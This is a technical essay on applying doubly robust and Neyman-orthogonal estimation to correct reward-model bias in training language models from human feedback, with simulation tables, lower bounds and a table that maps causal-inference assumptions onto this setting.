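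Checking the reward model against held-out labels from the same raters won't expose a bias the model learned from them. A developer needs a small set of better labels, perhaps from rested and well-trained raters, on a random sample of the same comparisons. Prediction-powered inference can then use these to correct for bias in the ordinary labels, though the number of better labels still limits its precision. The developer also has to decide whose judgments count as correct, which is not a statistical question.

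### When both nuisance estimates are wrong

Double robustness protects against errors in either the reward model or the estimated reference probabilities, but when both are wrong, the correction can make the value estimate worse. It multiplies each reward error by $1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the developer overestimates the reference probability, this factor lies between 0 and 1 and the error shrinks. If the estimate is less than half the true probability, the factor is below −1 and the error grows. In the three-response example, if the developer estimates the third response's reference probability as 0.05 instead of 0.33, the corrected value of the policy trained with $\beta=0.5$ is −5.7, even though no response has a reward below zero. The true value is 0.26, so the uncorrected estimate of 1.32 is much closer.

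Such underestimates are likely for long responses because errors multiply across tokens. If the estimated reference model gives each token a probability that is 1% too low, the unclipped correction turns a reward error of 1 on a 100-token response into an error of −1.7.

In *Demystifying Double Robustness*, Kang and Schafer (2008) found that two moderately wrong models can cause serious harm. They simulated a survey in which half the people don't reply. The true average answer is 210, but the average among people who reply is 200. Four hidden variables determine both a person's answer and the chance of a reply. The analyst sees only distorted versions of these variables and fits standard models to them. Both models look reasonable, and each one's predictions have a correlation of about 0.9 with the correct model's.

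The table shows the root mean squared error over 1,000 simulated surveys of each size.

| Method | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Regression alone, wrong outcome model | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Weighting alone, wrong reply model | 8.4 | 12.1 |
| Doubly robust, only the outcome model wrong | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Doubly robust, only the reply model wrong | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | 13.0 | 157.2 |

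A few enormous weights explain part of the last figure, but the doubly robust estimate's median error in the larger surveys was 5.3, compared with 1.2 for regression. Kang and Schafer limited the weights by sorting people into 25 groups by predicted answer and predicted chance of replying, and averaging within groups. This greatly reduced the error with two wrong models, to 2.5, but this method and all the other doubly robust methods they tried still did worse than regression.

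Critics questioned whether the example was typical. In their *Rejoinder* (2008), Kang and Schafer explain that they matched its main features to a real study, including how well the observed variables predict the answers. *Double-robust and efficient methods for estimating the causal effects* (2020) adapted the simulation to a treatment effect and compared more estimators. When both models were wrong, an estimator based on a regression model of the effect itself had the smallest bias and mean squared error. But that regression model was correct, because the reported simulations set the true effect to zero.

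Developers who record the reference probabilities avoid this failure. Those who have to estimate them can check whether the weights average 1 over the labelled data, as correct weights would. In the example with the estimate of 0.05, they average 5. This check can miss a problem with rare responses, because the responses with the largest weights may not appear in the dataset.

### Orthogonality holds only near the truth

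Neyman orthogonality concerns the slope of the estimate at the true nuisance values, so it limits the effect of small errors. Policy optimization tends to find large errors because it searches for responses with high scores.

For a given error in the reference probabilities, the correction leaves a fixed fraction of the reward error. When the third response's reference probability is estimated as 0.40, that fraction is one sixth. If the reward model overrated the response by 9 points, 1.5 points would remain, and training on the corrected value would give the same bad policy as plug-in training gave with the original error.

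In *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, Zhang, Luo and He (2026) use a simulation to show how quickly the benefit fades. They learned rules for deciding whom to treat after adding errors of a chosen size to the true treatment and outcome probabilities. An error of 1.00 in log-odds turns a probability of 50% into 73%, while an error of 0.13 turns it into 53%. The table shows the bias in the estimated regret of the chosen rule, multiplied by 100, with 1,000 people and three possible outcomes.

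| Typical error in log-odds | Bias without correction | Bias with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6 | 27.7 |
| 0.50 | 46.1 | 30.2 |
| 0.25 | 35.7 | 11.9 |
| 0.13 | 18.4 | 0.04 |

The correction removes nearly all the bias when errors are small, but only a third to a half of it when they are large. These errors were random, whereas policy optimization would also favour responses with the most harmful errors.

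If the developer knows the reference probabilities exactly and doesn't clip the weights, the correction removes reward errors of any size on average, and this problem disappears. Otherwise, it helps to keep the errors small by capping the reward model's scores or using a win probability as DRPO does.

### Choosing the best option is not smooth

Orthogonality also requires the slope to exist. The reward of the better of two responses is $\max(r_1,r_2)$, which has a kink where the two rewards tie. Raising one of the tied rewards raises the maximum, but lowering it has no effect. If the estimates of two tied rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimated maximum is 0.056 too high on average, and halving the errors only halves this bias.

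When two responses are tied for best, the best value is hard to estimate, but choosing either response is equally good. A method that estimates values more accurately may therefore not choose better policies.

The KL penalty removes the kink by replacing the maximum with the smooth function $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. This function bends more sharply as $\beta$ falls, so the plug-in loss grows in proportion to $1/\beta$. The kink returns when the developer always picks the highest-scoring response, as in best-of-$n$ sampling.

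Zhang and colleagues faced such kinks because their outcomes had an order but no numerical scale, like health rated from poor to excellent. They wanted to know how likely a treatment is to move someone to a better level. Nobody observes the same person both with and without treatment, so the data give only a lower and an upper bound on this probability, each a maximum or minimum over the levels. They chose the rule with the smallest worst-case regret within these bounds.

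To obtain a slope, they replaced each maximum with a weighted average that favours the largest value, then added an orthogonal correction. Let $s$ be the sharpness of this average, with higher values closer to the true maximum, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error of the outcome model. Smoothing adds two terms to the regret bound, of order

$$s^{-(1+\delta)} \quad\text{and}\quad s\,\varepsilon^2.$$

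Here $\delta$ describes how rare near-ties are. The chance that the top two values lie within $t$ of each other is at most proportional to $t^\delta$. Sharper averages reduce the first term but increase the second. With $\delta=1$, the outcome model's error has to shrink at least as fast as $n^{-3/8}$, instead of the usual $n^{-1/4}$. The condition also requires exact ties to have probability zero, which is doubtful for language because two paraphrases can be equally good.

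In their simulations, lower bias didn't always mean lower regret. The table gives the chosen rule's average regret relative to the best available rule, again multiplied by 100, in simulations with 1,000 people.

| Typical error in log-odds | 3 levels, uncorrected | 3 levels, corrected | 8 levels, uncorrected | 8 levels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
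| 0.13 | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 0.06 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.30 | 1.62 |

With three levels, the correction reduced regret at every error size shown. With eight levels and the smallest errors, it cut bias from 12.1 to 0.5 but raised regret from 0.30 to 1.62. The uncorrected method also did better with three levels when there were 5,000 people and the errors were very small.

A bias that affects every rule equally doesn't change which one looks best, but the noise added by the correction can. With eight levels, regret without the correction hardly depended on the size of the errors. The plug-in method probably kept choosing nearly the same rule, which happened to be close to the best. Smoothing made little difference in any of these settings, so both the gains and the losses came from the correction. Developers should therefore train with and without the correction and compare the true value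 of the resulting policies, measured with fresh labels.

### When the reward is the real target

Orthogonal estimation usually pairs a complicated nuisance with a simple target. A medical treatment's result may depend on hundreds of background variables, while the target is one average effect or a short rule for whom to treat. In *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017), Athey and Wager show that the same doubly robust scores can be used to estimate the average effect and to learn the rule. Because the target is simple, the analyst can pool thousands of residuals to correct a few quantities.

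An unrestricted KL-penalized policy is no simpler than the reward. The derivation of DPO shows that the ideal policy and the reference policy together determine every difference in reward between responses to the same prompt. The developer therefore can't expect to find the ideal policy from a rough estimate of the reward.

The correction then has little to pool. Suppose the developer has $n$ labels for the prompt, of which $n_y$ are on response $y$ and average $\bar r_y$. If the policy can treat each response separately, training on the corrected value is the same as training on the reward

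$$r_\phi(y) + \frac{n_y}{n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\big(\bar r_y - r_\phi(y)\big).$$

For a common response, the fraction is close to 1, so the reward model's prediction nearly cancels out and the corrected reward is close to the average label. For a response without labels, the fraction is zero and the score doesn't change. For a rare response with one label, the fraction can be very large. With 10,000 labels and a reference probability of one in a million, the fraction is 100, so a label half a point above the prediction raises the reward by 50 points.

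Foster and Syrgkanis's bound leads to a similar conclusion. Orthogonality shrinks the part of the loss that comes from the reward model, but the second stage has its own estimation error. If the policy class is as rich as the reward model, that error is typically about as large as the squared reward error that plug-in training would have left.

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a residual on one response can improve how the model handles others. How much this helps is unclear, because the DRPO experiments didn't isolate the effect of the correction.

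The correction is much easier to justify when the choice is simple, such as setting $\beta$ or picking one of several finished policies. In the three-response example, the reward model gives the policies trained with $\beta=0.5$ and $\beta=2$ values of 1.32 and 1.01, which ranks the worse one higher. The corrected values are 0.26 and 0.35, and 10,000 labels are enough to tell them apart despite sampling noise.

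### What no correction can guarantee

A better formula might seem able to remove the remaining product of errors. Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, show that this is impossible without more knowledge. In their setting, the analyst has estimates from black-box models and knows only that their mean squared errors are at most $u$ and $v$. One of their targets is the covariance between treatment and outcome that background variables don't explain. For this target, every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least order

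$$u\,v + \frac1n,$$

and the ordinary orthogonal estimator achieves this rate. The plug-in estimator's bound has the additional terms $u$ and $v$. With $u=v=0.01$ and 10,000 records, the two bounds are about 0.0002 and 0.02, before constants.

The proof adds many tiny bumps, each randomly up or down, to the estimated functions. These bumps change the target but are too small and numerous to detect from the data. No method can tell which version of the functions produced the data, so every method must be wrong for at least one version.

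*Structure-agnostic Optimality of Doubly Robust Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves matching limits for average treatment effects, including the weighted averages used to evaluate a fixed treatment policy. These limits hold even if the analyst knows how people fare without treatment, and even if the nuisance errors are small everywhere instead of only on average. *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Lower Bounds for General Linear Functional Estimation* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2025) extends the theory to targets that are linear in the nuisance. The value of a fixed language model policy is such a target because it is an average of rewards.

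These results rule out a method that always improves on the product of errors. They don't cover the choice of a policy. When the developer knows the reference probabilities, only sampling noise remains.

The correction may not always beat the plug-in estimate. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that for their other two targets, the plug-in estimate can do better if the first-stage estimates are extremely accurate, because it adds no sampling noise. The same could happen if a developer fitted a reward model to 100,000 labels and corrected it with only 200.

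An estimator with the best worst-case rate can still do worse than another estimator in easier cases. Liu, Mukherjee and Robins (2026) show this for those same two targets in *On the Asymptotic Inadmissibility of Double Machine Learning Estimators Under Structure-Agnostic Models*. In large samples, a second-order correction is never noticeably worse than the ordinary one and is sometimes much better, because the remaining bias is a squared error and subtracting part of it always helps. For the covariance and for treatment effects, the bias is a product of two different errors and can have either sign, so subtracting part of it can make the total larger. The bias in estimating the value of a language model policy is also a product of two different errors.

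Liu and colleagues also describe tests of whether the two errors are small enough for ordinary confidence intervals to be valid. For treatment effects, a failed test is evidence that they aren't, but passing doesn't prove that they are, because no test can detect every large error.

Methods can do better if they use more than the finished estimates. *Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data, from its stochastic error, which comes from limited data. The paper studies a treatment effect when the analyst can't estimate how people came to be treated. Similarly, a developer may not know which models wrote the responses in a public dataset.

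| | Error bound, up to constants | With $n=10{,}000$, $a=0.01$, $e=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary orthogonal estimator | $n^{-1/2}+a+e$ | 0.12 |
| Gu and colleagues' estimator | $n^{-1/2}+a+e^2$ | 0.03 |

Here $a$ is the outcome model's approximation error and $e$ is its stochastic error. With the new method, it is better to use a more flexible outcome model than usual, because extra flexibility reduces $a$ and the method tolerates the larger $e$. The method needs access to the whole class of functions that the model could have learned, so a finished reward model alone isn't enough. It also doesn't reduce the first-order effect of $a$. *Optimal use of a black-box learner in semiparametric estimation* (2026) shows that, given only such error budgets, knowing that the functions are approximately sparse and linear doesn't improve the worst-case rate.

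### How the assumptions carry over

Causal inference usually assumes consistency, ignorability and overlap, which Jin and Syrgkanis state for treatment effects. The table pairs these and the other conditions for a reliable correction with their counterparts in training from human feedback.

| Assumption in causal inference | Counterpart in training from human feedback | Does it usually hold? |
|---|---|---|
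| Consistency: the recorded outcome is the true result of the treatment received | Labels equal the true reward on average | Doubtful, because raters can share biases |
| Ignorability: given the background variables, treatment is unrelated to how each person would fare | Given the prompt, which responses get labels is unrelated to how people would judge them | Yes, if the developer selects them at random; often not for clicks or voluntary votes |
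| Overlap: everyone has some chance of each treatment | Every response the policy may give appears often enough in the labelled data | Near the reference policy; less and less as training continues |
| The analyst knows or can estimate the treatment probabilities | The developer knows or can estimate the reference probabilities | Yes, if recorded; hard to achieve for long responses in public datasets |
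| One person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome | A label doesn't depend on what else the rater has seen | Uncertain; fatigue or distressing material could matter |
| Records are independent | Raters make independent errors | Uncertain; raters often share instructions and working conditions |
| The product of the nuisance errors is small | Reward errors times errors in the reference probabilities are small on the policy's responses | Yes, with exact probabilities; otherwise doubtful after strong optimization |
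| Each record's nuisance estimates come from other records | The reward model and the correction use different labels | Yes, if the developer splits the labels or uses cross-fitting |
| The target is simpler than the nuisance | The developer wants one policy's value or a choice among a few policies | Yes for evaluation; not for training an unrestricted policy |
| The objective is smooth, or near-ties are rare | A KL penalty of fixed strength smooths the choice between responses | Yes with a moderate penalty; not for always picking the top response |
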